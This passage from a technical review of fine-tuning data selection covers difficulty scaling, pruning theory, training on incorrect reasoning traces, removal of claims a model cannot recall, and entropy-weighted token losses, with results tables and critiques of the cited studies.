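Training on the medium third gave the best results for one math dataset, and training on the easy third did for the other. But difficulty is relative to each dataset, so the medium third of one could be as difficult as the hard third of another.

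They then took training sets of several sizes from OpenR1-Math and removed either the longest or the shortest tenth of the solutions. Removing the longest solutions helped when the set was small and hurt when it was large. Removing the shortest did little for small sets but helped large ones. The filtered sets were smaller than the full sets, so the gains can't come from extra training. A developer who tests a filter on a small pilot set could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about using it on the full dataset.

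### Varying size and difficulty together

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted OpenMath's 3.2 million worked solutions by length into seven ranges, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each range they drew sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples, doubling the size each time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each set for one pass and scored the resulting models by their average accuracy on three math tests.

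For a given number of examples, accuracy rose with difficulty up to a peak and then fell. The peak moved toward harder problems as the sets grew. For a given difficulty, more data helped until accuracy leveled off, which happened sooner with easy problems. The 7B model benefited from a wider range of difficulties than the 1.5B model did. Llama-3.2-3B showed much the same pattern on OpenMath, as did the smaller Qwen model on science questions.

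Solution length is a questionable measure of difficulty. It tracks difficulty to some extent, since a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, solved problems with longer solutions less often. But a solution can also be long because its author rambled or took a wrong turn. Length also changes the amount of training text. A set of 8,000 solutions from the longest range contains at least 128 million tokens, while 8,000 from the shortest contain at most 8 million, so training on the longer set takes far more compute.

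To check their measure, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two others. The first was the base model's average loss per token on the solution. The best range was 0.6 to 0.8 with little data (a typical token probability of about one half) and 1.2 to 1.4 with more data (about 0.27). The second was how often the 72B model failed the problem. The best range rose from below 25% with little data to between 25% and 50% with more, so the hardest problems were not the best choice even with plenty of data.

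Loss is the closest of the three measures to a measure of conflict, because it reflects how low a probability the base model assigns to the given solution. But none of the three is an agreement score. Because each run used a single range of difficulty, the experiment can show which range to favor for a given data budget, but not what fraction of the hardest examples to keep in a mixed dataset.

Larger sets also meant more training. With batches of 64, a single pass over 1,000 examples takes 16 updates, while a pass over 128,000 takes 2,000. Liu and colleagues report that the training loss had converged in all their experiments, and they attribute the poor results to too few examples. Repeating the small sets until they had as many updates as the larger ones would test this explanation more directly.

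### Synthetic arithmetic problems

Real solutions differ in style and quality as well as difficulty, so Liu and colleagues turned to iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems in which the number of operations sets the difficulty. In one problem, a travel backpack holds 7 calculators and a multi-day pack holds 8 times as many. A rucksack holds 22 times as many hole punchers as the total number of calculators in the other two packs. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The multi-day pack therefore holds 10 calculators (8 × 7 = 56, which becomes 10), the total is 17, and the rucksack holds 6 hole punchers (22 × 17 = 374, which becomes 6).

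They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one on problems with 2 to 6 operations and a stronger one on problems with 2 to 8. They then fine-tuned each version on sets of different sizes and difficulties and tested it on 950 problems, 50 for each number of operations from 2 to 20. The results, averaged over three random seeds, showed the same patterns as OpenMath, but more clearly. The best difficulty was higher for the stronger starting model and rose with the amount of data.

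Training on easy problems made the model better at easy test problems but worse at hard ones. Training on very hard problems with too little data made it worse at every difficulty level, including on problems it could solve before. With more data, training on hard problems began to improve results on hard test problems.

The damage at every level resembles the collapse that Zhong and colleagues saw when they trained models only on the most-missed medical questions. Those groups had about 2,544 questions each. A larger group might have done less harm, but that is far from certain, because multiple-choice answers without working give a model little method to learn, however many there are.

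Liu and colleagues also tried an objective that gives less weight to improbable tokens. It did better than ordinary SFT when the problems were too hard for the amount of data, but ordinary SFT did better once there was enough data.

### Two sources of error

Liu and colleagues explain these results with two gaps. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training examples and on new problems of the same kind. It is large when the model has trained on only a few hard problems. The extrapolation gap is the further drop in performance when the test problems differ from the training problems. It is large when a model trained on easy problems is tested on hard ones. More data shrinks the generalization gap but leaves the extrapolation gap roughly unchanged, so harder training problems become a better choice as the dataset grows.

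They support this with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee from learning theory. It treats the model's parameters as random, with one distribution before fine-tuning ($\pi_{\text{pre}}$) and another after it ($\pi_{\text{train}}$). The argument has three steps:

1. Measure the average loss on the $n$ training examples.
2. Add an allowance for new problems of the same kind. It grows with the KL divergence between the two parameter distributions and shrinks as $n$ grows.
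3. Add an allowance for the difference between the training and test problems.

Together these give

$$L_{\text{test}} \le L_{\text{train}} + C\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{train}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pre}}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C\cdot\mathrm{TV}$$

where $C$ is the largest possible loss and the inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. TV is the total variation distance between the training and test problems, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

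Suppose that $C = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the training loss is zero. With invented values for the other quantities, the bound on the test loss is:

| Training problems | KL divergence | TV | Bound for 1,000 examples | Bound for 16,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Hard | 400 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The bound gives a better guarantee for easy problems at 1,000 examples and for hard ones at 16,000, which matches the experiments. But this assumes that hard problems move the model further from its starting point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not imply this, and they use it only to interpret their results. The bound also requires the loss to have a maximum, but the usual SFT loss grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero.

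The TV term has a more serious problem with the arithmetic experiment. The test problems are spread evenly over 19 levels of difficulty, so a training set drawn from any one level has a total variation distance of 18/19 from the test, whether its problems have 6 operations or 14. The term therefore stays the same when the training problems get harder, although it is supposed to explain why harder ones help. A 12-operation problem is presumably closer to a 14-operation problem than to a 6-operation one, but total variation doesn't measure that kind of similarity. The two gaps sensibly describe the test results, but the mathematics adds little evidence for them.

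### The theory of data pruning

Theorists had already found a link between difficulty and data size in much simpler models. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studied the perceptron, a classifier that gives one of two labels depending on which side of a flat boundary an input falls. The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and a "teacher" perceptron labels every one correctly. Inputs are harder the closer they are to the boundary.

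Which of these examples a student should keep depends on how many there were to start with, relative to the number of parameters. When examples are scarce, the student should keep the easy ones, which show roughly where the boundary lies. When they are plentiful, it should keep the hard ones, which fix the boundary's exact position. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same change in the best choice with an image classifier.

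In practice, the difficulty scores come from an imperfect scorer. In the theory, if the scorer's boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Such scorers are still fairly good. At 10 degrees, the two boundaries disagree on only 10/180, or 5.6%, of inputs. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more pessimistically that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains.

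Sorscher and colleagues assumed that every label was right. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) drops that assumption. It also assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear classifier, but separates the true labels from a "generator" that labels the training data and an "oracle" that chooses which examples to keep. The generator mislabels a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the inputs, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the generator's direction and the true one.

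They proved that, for very large datasets with a fixed fraction of examples to keep and a nearly perfect oracle, the best examples to keep depend on the generator. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest test error if the generator is also nearly perfect, while keeping the easiest is best if the generator is poor.

A calculation with $\rho = 0.9$ shows why. The generator mislabels about 14% of all inputs, and its mistakes cluster near the true boundary. Someone who kept only the hardest quarter of the inputs would therefore train on labels that are wrong about 37% of the time, compared with only 0.2% for the easiest quarter. Faulty exam answers are similarly concentrated among low-scoring examples.

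Dohmatob and colleagues also asked whether to prune at all. They simulated small and large datasets with strong and poor generators, and compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random selection. Using all the data was best in three of the four cases, and aggressive pruning was better only when data were plentiful and the generator was strong. This is compatible with the advice to keep easy examples when data are scarce, because that advice is for someone who must choose a fixed number of examples, while the simulations also allow keeping everything.

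Experiments on ImageNet, a large image dataset, tested the theory with a model that labeled the images and judged their difficulty. Keeping the easy images worked better than keeping the hard ones when that model had trained on 160,000 images, but worse when it had trained on 1.2 million.

Dohmatob and colleagues are less convincing when they apply their theory to language models. They cite a result in which training on 1,000 carefully chosen math examples gave 56.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the two scores differ by one question. On the hardest AIME questions, more data mostly helped. Accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000, 47.9% with 114,000 and 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by treating the base model as the generator, strong on average questions and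 weak on hard ones. But stronger models wrote many of the solutions in these datasets, so a weak base model doesn't imply poor labels.

### Translation with a glossary

In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) varied the share of hard examples while keeping the amount of data constant. They trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model to use the terms in a glossary. For example, Spanish-speaking programmers use the English term "pull request", but a translation system may write "solicitud de extracción" unless the glossary lists the English term.

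To sort the training examples, they had an earlier version of the model translate each text without the glossary. An example was easy if the model used every required term anyway and hard if it missed at least one. About 52% of the pool was hard.

Each run included 76,000 glossary examples, evenly divided among 19 language directions, and the same 682,431 examples of other translation and editing tasks. Only the share of hard examples among the 76,000 changed. This table gives the percentage of required terms that the trained models used correctly when translating from English:

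| Hard examples | Into German | Into Spanish | Into Russian | All 1,589 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 78.7 |
| 25% | 90.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 86.7 |
| 50% | 91.0 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 86.3 |
| Random sample (about 52%) | 93.0 | 88.3 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| 75% | 93.0 | 89.9 | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| 100% | 92.3 | 90.9 | 86.2 | 89.9 |

Replacing all the easy glossary examples with hard ones raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Replacing a quarter of them, only 2.5% of the full training set, achieved 71% of that gain, so a small number of hard examples can evidently teach this skill. General translation quality did not suffer.

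The differences above 25% are much less certain than the 8-point rise from 0% to 25%. The random sample had almost the same share of hard examples as the 50% run, but scored 2.2 points higher. Liao and Melero write that its score matches what they would expect from its share of hard examples, but the table doesn't support this. If mixtures this similar can differ by 2.2 points, the 1.3-point lead of the all-hard set over the random sample could also be chance. Their significance tests account for the choice of test sentences but not for variation between training runs.

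These hard examples are not conflicting facts, because the prompt contains the required term. The model has to read the glossary and use that term instead of its usual translation, but it doesn't have to memorize the term or unlearn its own translation, which may be good when no glossary applies. Easy examples don't teach the model to follow the glossary, since it can get them right without looking there. The experiment has no run without glossary examples, so it can't show whether the easy ones helped a little or taught the model to ignore the glossary.

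The Russian results are the best evidence that the model learned a skill. None of the glossary examples included Russian, yet accuracy in Russian rose by 15.7 points, more than in either of the other languages. The hospital with the new dosing guideline could similarly train the model to follow a guideline included in the prompt, especially where the guideline contradicts the model's memory. The model might then also follow the next revision without further training.

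### Mixing long and short reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the written-out working that leads to an answer. Developers often fine-tune small models on traces from larger ones, and long traces can be hard to learn from even when the problem and the answer stay the same. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, gave models the same 7,500 math problems with either long or short traces. These are the average scores on five math tests for the Qwen2.5 models:

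| Model size | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Models with up to 3B parameters did better with short traces, and larger models with long ones. For Llama models, the change came between 3B and 8B. Small models that specialized in math had less trouble with long traces than general models of the same size, so prior knowledge of the subject seems to matter as well as size.

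The 3B Qwen model did better with a mixture of long and short traces than with either kind alone. It scored 45.9 with 20% long traces and 80% short ones. Mixing traces from a large and a small teacher in the same proportion gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 for the individual teachers. Llama-3.2-3B also improved with a mixture of long and short traces, scoring 35.1.

The exact share of 20% may not be reliable, because Li and colleagues compared several shares and reported the one with the highest average. Of the 2.5-point gain over short traces, 1.5 points come from the mixture answering three more questions correctly on AMC 2023, a test of 40 questions. The broader finding that a minority of long traces can help a small model is more credible, since it held for two models and two kinds of mixture.

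*Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) mixes long and short traces for a different purpose, which is to make a model's answers shorter without making them less accurate. It tests only a few mixing ratios, so its results don't show which ratio is best.

### Traces with wrong answers

Developers usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 math problems, then trained some models on the 22,222 correct traces and others on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On math tests, the models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones.

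Yu and colleagues also retested the models on the problems from their own training sets. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of these before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training on incorrect traces, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. Training on a wrong answer to a factual question would hardly help a model give the right one. They conclude that the model mainly learns how to reason step by step and doesn't memorize the answers.

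Incorrect traces helped most when correct ones were scarce. With 512 correct traces, adding five times as many incorrect ones raised the average score on five math tests from 20.4% to 26.4%. This also made the dataset six times larger and training proportionally longer, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. The result supports keeping incorrect traces when the alternative is a much smaller dataset, but not choosing them over correct ones.

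*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3%. The scores on the HMMT 2025 competition were 53.3% and 33.3%. Filtering for correct answers removed many of the long traces on difficult problems, and the model may have had the most to learn from these. But the comparison did not include a random sample of 421 traces, so the smaller amount of data alone might explain the difference.

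Other experiments found much more harm. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, planted errors such as wrong sums, invented numbers and missing steps in the solutions to GSM8K's school math problems, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on them. The errors usually carried through to the final answer, but some versions corrupted only the working or only the answer. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from 0 to 100%, average accuracy fell steadily from 43.61% to 13.80%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The base model had solved 21.99% with only one attempt per problem, so training on fully corrupted data made it worse.

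The type of error probably explains much of the disagreement. A capable model's trace can reach a wrong answer after many sound steps, whereas Misra and colleagues made sure that every corrupted example contained a definite mistake. Chandra and colleagues found the same contrast within one study, where mostly sound solutions with wrong final answers worked well but thoroughly flawed ones did not. A wrong final answer is therefore a poor reason to discard a long trace, and it would be better to check how much of the reasoning is sound.

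The effect of corrupted SFT examples also depends on later training. Misra and colleagues followed each SFT run with reinforcement learning on the uncorrupted problems, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst model finished only 1.83 points below the one first trained on correct solutions. Reinforcement learning without SFT reached only 35%, so the corrupted examples still taught the model something useful, most likely the answer format.

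Even eight three-line addition exercises with wrong sums were enough for the model to reach 69.30% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.93% for eight with correct sums. Such a large gap between similar sets suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Still, filtering incorrect traces seems much less important when reinforcement learning with a reliable answer key will follow.

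### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Two studies of other training methods found clearer benefits from dropping the hardest items. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the preferred response in a pair over the rejected one. They trained several models on parts of the data and ranked the pairs from easiest to hardest by the loss of models that had not seen them. For Qwen2.5 models, the best cutoff rose from the easiest 64% of pairs at 3B parameters to the easiest 81% at 14B.

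On another dataset, keeping the easiest half raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%. Some of this gain may come from longer responses, which the method tends to favor, but the length-corrected win rate also rose, from 15.1% to 27.1%. Mislabeled pairs don't seem to be the main problem, since swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs did not help.

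Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning with GRPO. In this method, a model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on either all five difficulty levels of a math dataset or only the three easiest:

| Model size | All five levels | Three easiest levels |
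|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| 1.5B | 36.6 | 38.4 |
| 3B | 47.0 | 46.9 |

Training on only the easier problems took about 45% as many steps as training on the full set. For the 1.5B model, training on a random sample of the same size from all five levels gave worse results than training on the full set, so the benefit came from removing hard problems and not from training less.

These results agree with Liu and colleagues that larger models can use harder examples, but the GRPO cutoffs don't apply to SFT. In GRPO, a model that never answers a problem correctly has no correct attempt to learn from. SFT provides a worked solution, so a model can learn from a problem it has never solved.

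## Interventions inside an example: removing claims and down-weighting tokens

Discarding a long answer to remove a few unfamiliar claims can also remove many familiar ones. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues split 3,467 answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced instruction dataset, into single claims. Qwen3-4B failed to recall 13% of the claims, but discarding every answer that contained one of them would remove 67% of the answers.

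Instead of dropping a whole example, a developer can cut the unfamiliar claims out of its answer before training, or leave the text unchanged and give some of its tokens less weight in the loss.

### Removing claims the model cannot recall

Becker and colleagues call their method Recall Rewrite. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, does everything except answer the test questions:

1. It splits an answer into claims and marks those that depend on knowledge. Opinions, context and general reasoning always stay in.
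2. It writes five questions about each marked claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each response supports the claim, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting response and at most two drew a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

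Processing the whole dataset cost about $44. Most edits were light, and the median rewritten answer kept 97% of its original length. One original answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten answer leaves the figure out. Recall Rewrite treats a consistent wrong answer from the model the same way as a lack of knowledge.

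The test also removes some claims the model probably knows. About 19% of the deleted claims had no contradicting response. In one case, the model kept describing "language models" when the claim was about "large language models", and GPT-5-mini judged most of the responses unrelated.

### Accuracy and refusals

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for five passes on the original or the rewritten answers, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. An automatic fact-checker compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia page. The biography score is the share of claims in each response that were supported, averaged over responses. A refusal counts as fully supported.

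| | Ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Biography score | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims (approximate) | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Supported share of all claims | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The 252 refusals contribute 50 of the 76.4 points. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people both models wrote about. For them, the supported share rose from about 49% to 56%, so the biographies improved by about 8 points, not 42. They also became shorter, and the average number of true claims fell from 14.7 to 10.3.

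Still, most of the model's refusals were justified. For 224 of the 252 people it declined to describe, fewer than 40% of the ordinary SFT model's claims were true. One of them was Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom the ordinary model described as a Swedish singer. On WildHalu, a test with 500 subjects of more varied kinds, the score rose from 74.4 to 84.1, but the refusals were less accurate. The model refused 55 times, and in eight of those cases the ordinary model had given a mostly correct answer. One of those answers was about Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, and all 21 of its claims were correct.

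The model also refused some requests that need no facts. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The rewritten training data explains this behavior, as it contained 302 refusals, including one to "Tell me a funny joke!" Otherwise the model's general abilities declined only slightly, averaging 68.9 on four tests compared with 69.8 under ordinary SFT.

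OLMo 3 7B showed the same trade-off. The share of its biography claims that were supported rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, but its refusals rose from 3 to 120 and the number of supported claims fell by 30%.

### Varying the share of known claims

The comparison above changes several things at once, so Becker and colleagues also built three training sets that differ mainly in their share of known claims. Each has the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Among the claims that depend on knowledge, either all, half or none are known to Qwen3-4B:

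| Known claims in training | Biography refusals | Supported claims | Supported share | Biography score | WildHalu supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 | 79.0% |

Half unknown claims did as much damage to accuracy as all unknown claims. The whole improvement lies somewhere between 50% and 100% known, and the experiment has no setting in that range. The original answers are there, at about 79% known, so the results can't tell a developer whether a few unknown claims would be harmless. (Answers in the 0% set are also shorter, with 12.6 claims on average compared with 16.5 in the fully known set.)

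All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but one refused 214 times and another only 4. In the fully known set, the training examples give answers where the model has the knowledge and refusals where much of it is missing, so the model can learn to connect refusing with missing knowledge. Unknown claims in the ordinary answers break that connection. This supports the explanation Gekhman and colleagues favored, that unknown examples teach a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues' evidence for interference between similar facts concerns the loss of old knowledge, which this experiment did not measure, so both effects may be real.

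In an appendix, Becker and colleagues varied how strict the recall test is, this time with 100 refusals in every training set:

| Rule for keeping a claim | Claims kept | Biography refusals | Supported claims | Supported share | WildHalu supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions supported by both responses | 53.6% | 65 | 3,198 | 49.8% | 82.3% |
| No contradictions allowed | 62.3% | 40 | 2,802 | 49.3% | 84.3% |
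| Standard rule | 79.4% | 66 | 2,989 | 43.9% | 82.8% |
| One supporting question is enough | 83.2% | 34 | 3,854 | 43.0% | 80.9% |
| Contradictions ignored | 84.7% | 38 | 3,870 | 43.2% | 80.5% |

("Claims kept" refers to claims that depend on knowledge.) Stricter rules tend to produce a model that writes fewer true claims, but a larger share of its claims are true. No rule gives both the most true claims and the largest share. The rules also don't correspond to retained fractions, because a stricter rule removes additional claims that the model may well know, rather than a random part of the unknown ones.

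Both the main experiment and this one use the standard rule. With 302 refusals in training, the biography score was 76.4 and the supported share was 56.2%, compared with 49.7 and 43.9% with 100 refusals. Most of the headline gain therefore depends on teaching the model to refuse, and claim removal alone contributes much less.

### Other ways to fit answers to the model's knowledge

An older method replaces the whole answer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) keeps human answers for prompts such as story requests and uses the base model's own responses for prompts that call for facts. The idea came from a pilot experiment in which Llama-2-7B wrote biographies that were 39% correct from memory and 55% correct with retrieved documents. Training the model on the biographies written with retrieval made its own biographies 35.7% correct, compared with 37.9% after training on those written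 from memory. In the full experiment, on Llama-2-70B, the biography score rose from 44.7 with human answers to 49.5 with FLAME, and a judge model rated the two sets of responses about equally.

Becker and colleagues found no such benefit on Qwen3-4B. FLAME trains on the model's own answers, which contain many false claims when the model is small. The team therefore tried a variant, Evidence Rewrite, that checks these answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims.

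Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, remove claims from the given answer, as Recall Rewrite does, but read the model's uncertainty from its token probabilities. Suppose an answer says that a bridge opened in 1932. At that point the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.5, other years 0.3, and words that aren't years 0.2. Their measure ignores the last group, since it reflects phrasing more than fact, and divides 0.5 by 0.8 to get 0.625. If the rest of the claim is certain, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Their method, UNIT-cut, removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset. (A sister method, UNIT-ref, leaves the answer intact and adds a list of the doubtful claims at the end.)

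UNIT-cut made the models more truthful in all 16 combinations of model and training data, on both biographies and WildHalu. With one full dataset, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50.2% to 70.5% true claims on biographies, while Qwen2.5-14B gained only 4.9 points. Llama's responses became less informative every time, which may explain part of its gain. The models trained for only three passes over the data, which suggests that early stopping protects long answers less well than the short factual ones that Gekhman and colleagues studied.

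Becker and colleagues put these methods through the same training and the same biography test:

| Method | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite, 100 refusals in training | 66 | 2,989 | 43.9% |
| Recall Rewrite, 302 refusals in training | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

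UNIT-cut looks better here than in the main comparison, where it scored 43.1. It kept nearly all the supported claims that ordinary SFT produced and raised their share of all claims by 9 points, with no extra refusals. Recall Rewrite is the better choice for a developer who wants the model to decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

In *NILE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add the model's own knowledge to the training answers instead of removing claims that fall outside it. They prompt the base model for background on each question and have GPT-4 revise the given answer to include it. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the revised answers raised its win rate in a test of general helpfulness from 10.8% to 13.7%. Training on GPT-4 revisions made without the background raised it to 12.4%, so about half of the gain came from GPT-4's rewriting.

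NILE then scores each revised answer by how much the background helps the model predict it, and restores the original answer if the score is low. Restoring 1–2% of the originals generally worked better than restoring none, 5% or 10%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence for a middle ground between consistent and inconsistent data. The differences are small, however, and the published formula gives a lower score when the background makes an answer more probable. It divides the answer's average log-probability with the background by its average log-probability without it, and both are negative. Going from −1.0 to −0.5 therefore gives a score of 0.5, whereas background that has no effect gives 1. If the code follows the formula, the filter discards the revisions that best match the model's knowledge.

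### Tokens where the model is confident and the answer disagrees

Weighting tokens doesn't require a second model to rewrite the text. Diao and colleagues focus on what they call confident conflicts, where the base model assigns a low probability to the answer's next token and nearly all the probability to a different one.

Fitting such a token changes the scores of all the other tokens as well as its own. If $z_v$ is the raw score for token $v$ and $y$ is the given token, the loss is

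$$\ell = -\log P(y) = -z_y + \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

and its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the given token and 0 for all others, so the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the target. Training moves each score against the gradient, which raises the given token's score in proportion to $1 - P(y)$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability.

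If a model gives the right dose a probability of 0.05 and the old dose 0.95, training pushes the right dose up with a strength of 0.95 and the old dose down with the same strength. If a second model is unsure and gives 20 doses, including the right one, a probability of 0.05 each, training pushes the right dose up equally hard but pushes each of the other 19 down with a strength of only 0.05.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to very large gradients in the confident case. In this example, though, the whole gradient has a length of 1.34 for the confident model and 0.97 for the unsure one, so it is less than 40% larger. The confident case is different because training must undo one strong preference, which may be tied to much else the model has learned.

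To distinguish the two cases, they use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v) \log P(v)$$

Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), multiplies each token's loss by $H / \ln 20$, calculated over the 20 most probable tokens. The weight is 0 if the model is certain of one token and 1 if all 20 are equally likely. The following table compares it with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which uses the given token's probability as its weight. The numbers are the upward push on the given token, treating the weight as fixed during each update:

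| Base model's prediction | Ordinary SFT | Entropy weight | Push with entropy weight | Push with DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong (0.05 given, 0.95 other) | 0.95 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| Uncertain (20 tokens at 0.05) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Confident and right (0.95 given, 0.05 other) | 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.003 | 0.048 |

Entropy weighting reduces the training update to a fifteenth where the model is confident and wrong, and leaves it unchanged where the model is uncertain. DFT gives both cases the same weight because the given token has the same probability in each.

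### Testing entropy weighting

Diao and colleagues first masked tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, removing them from the loss. This nearly eliminated the decline in general ability. They conclude that these confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. Masking an equal number of low-probability tokens with high entropy in a separate run would have strengthened the case, because removing any set of hard tokens might reduce forgetting.

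In the main experiment, they trained three models on 19,000 correct math solutions generated by a much larger model. The math score averages results on two years of the AIME competition and GSM8K. The general score averages results on MMLU, an instruction-following test, and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to.

| Method | Qwen3-4B math | Qwen3-4B general | Qwen2.5-32B math | Qwen2.5-32B general | GLM4-9B math | GLM4-9B general |
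|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 69.0 | 79.6 | 53.6 | 80.9 | 36.7 | 70.5 |
| FLOW | 69.2 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 40.4 | 71.4 |
| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
| TALR | 64.4 | 76.2 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 | 71.5 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

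On Qwen3-4B, EAFT matched ordinary SFT in math and lost only 1.0 point of general ability, while ordinary SFT lost 4.6. But this model had little to learn, since ordinary SFT improved its math by just 1.1 points. Nearly all of EAFT's advantage in general ability also comes from one benchmark, CLUEWSC, where it scored 83.7 and ordinary SFT scored 74.5. On MMLU, their scores differ by 0.1 points.

The results for Qwen2.5-32B are better evidence. Ordinary SFT raised its math score by 22.7 points, and EAFT achieved 96% of that gain with a third of the loss in general ability. EAFT also scored 2.1 points higher than ordinary SFT on MMLU and 4.2 points higher on instruction following. GLM4-9B lost a lot of general ability under every method. Its MMLU score fell from 70.2 to 57.3 with ordinary SFT and to 60.8 with EAFT. Confident conflicts therefore can't be the only cause of forgetting, unless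 EAFT doesn't down-weight them enough.

FLOW, which weights whole examples rather than tokens, scored close to EAFT throughout, within 1.3 points on general ability. Weighting tokens therefore had a modest benefit in this experiment.

Diao and colleagues also compared the gradual weights with a hard cutoff. Masking the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy lowered Qwen3-4B's math score to 65.6, below its score before fine-tuning. They infer that confident conflicts carry information the model needs. But this cutoff uses entropy alone, so it also masks tokens that the model confidently predicts correctly, such as mathematical symbols and fixed syntax, and losing those could explain the drop.

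### Weighting by probability alone

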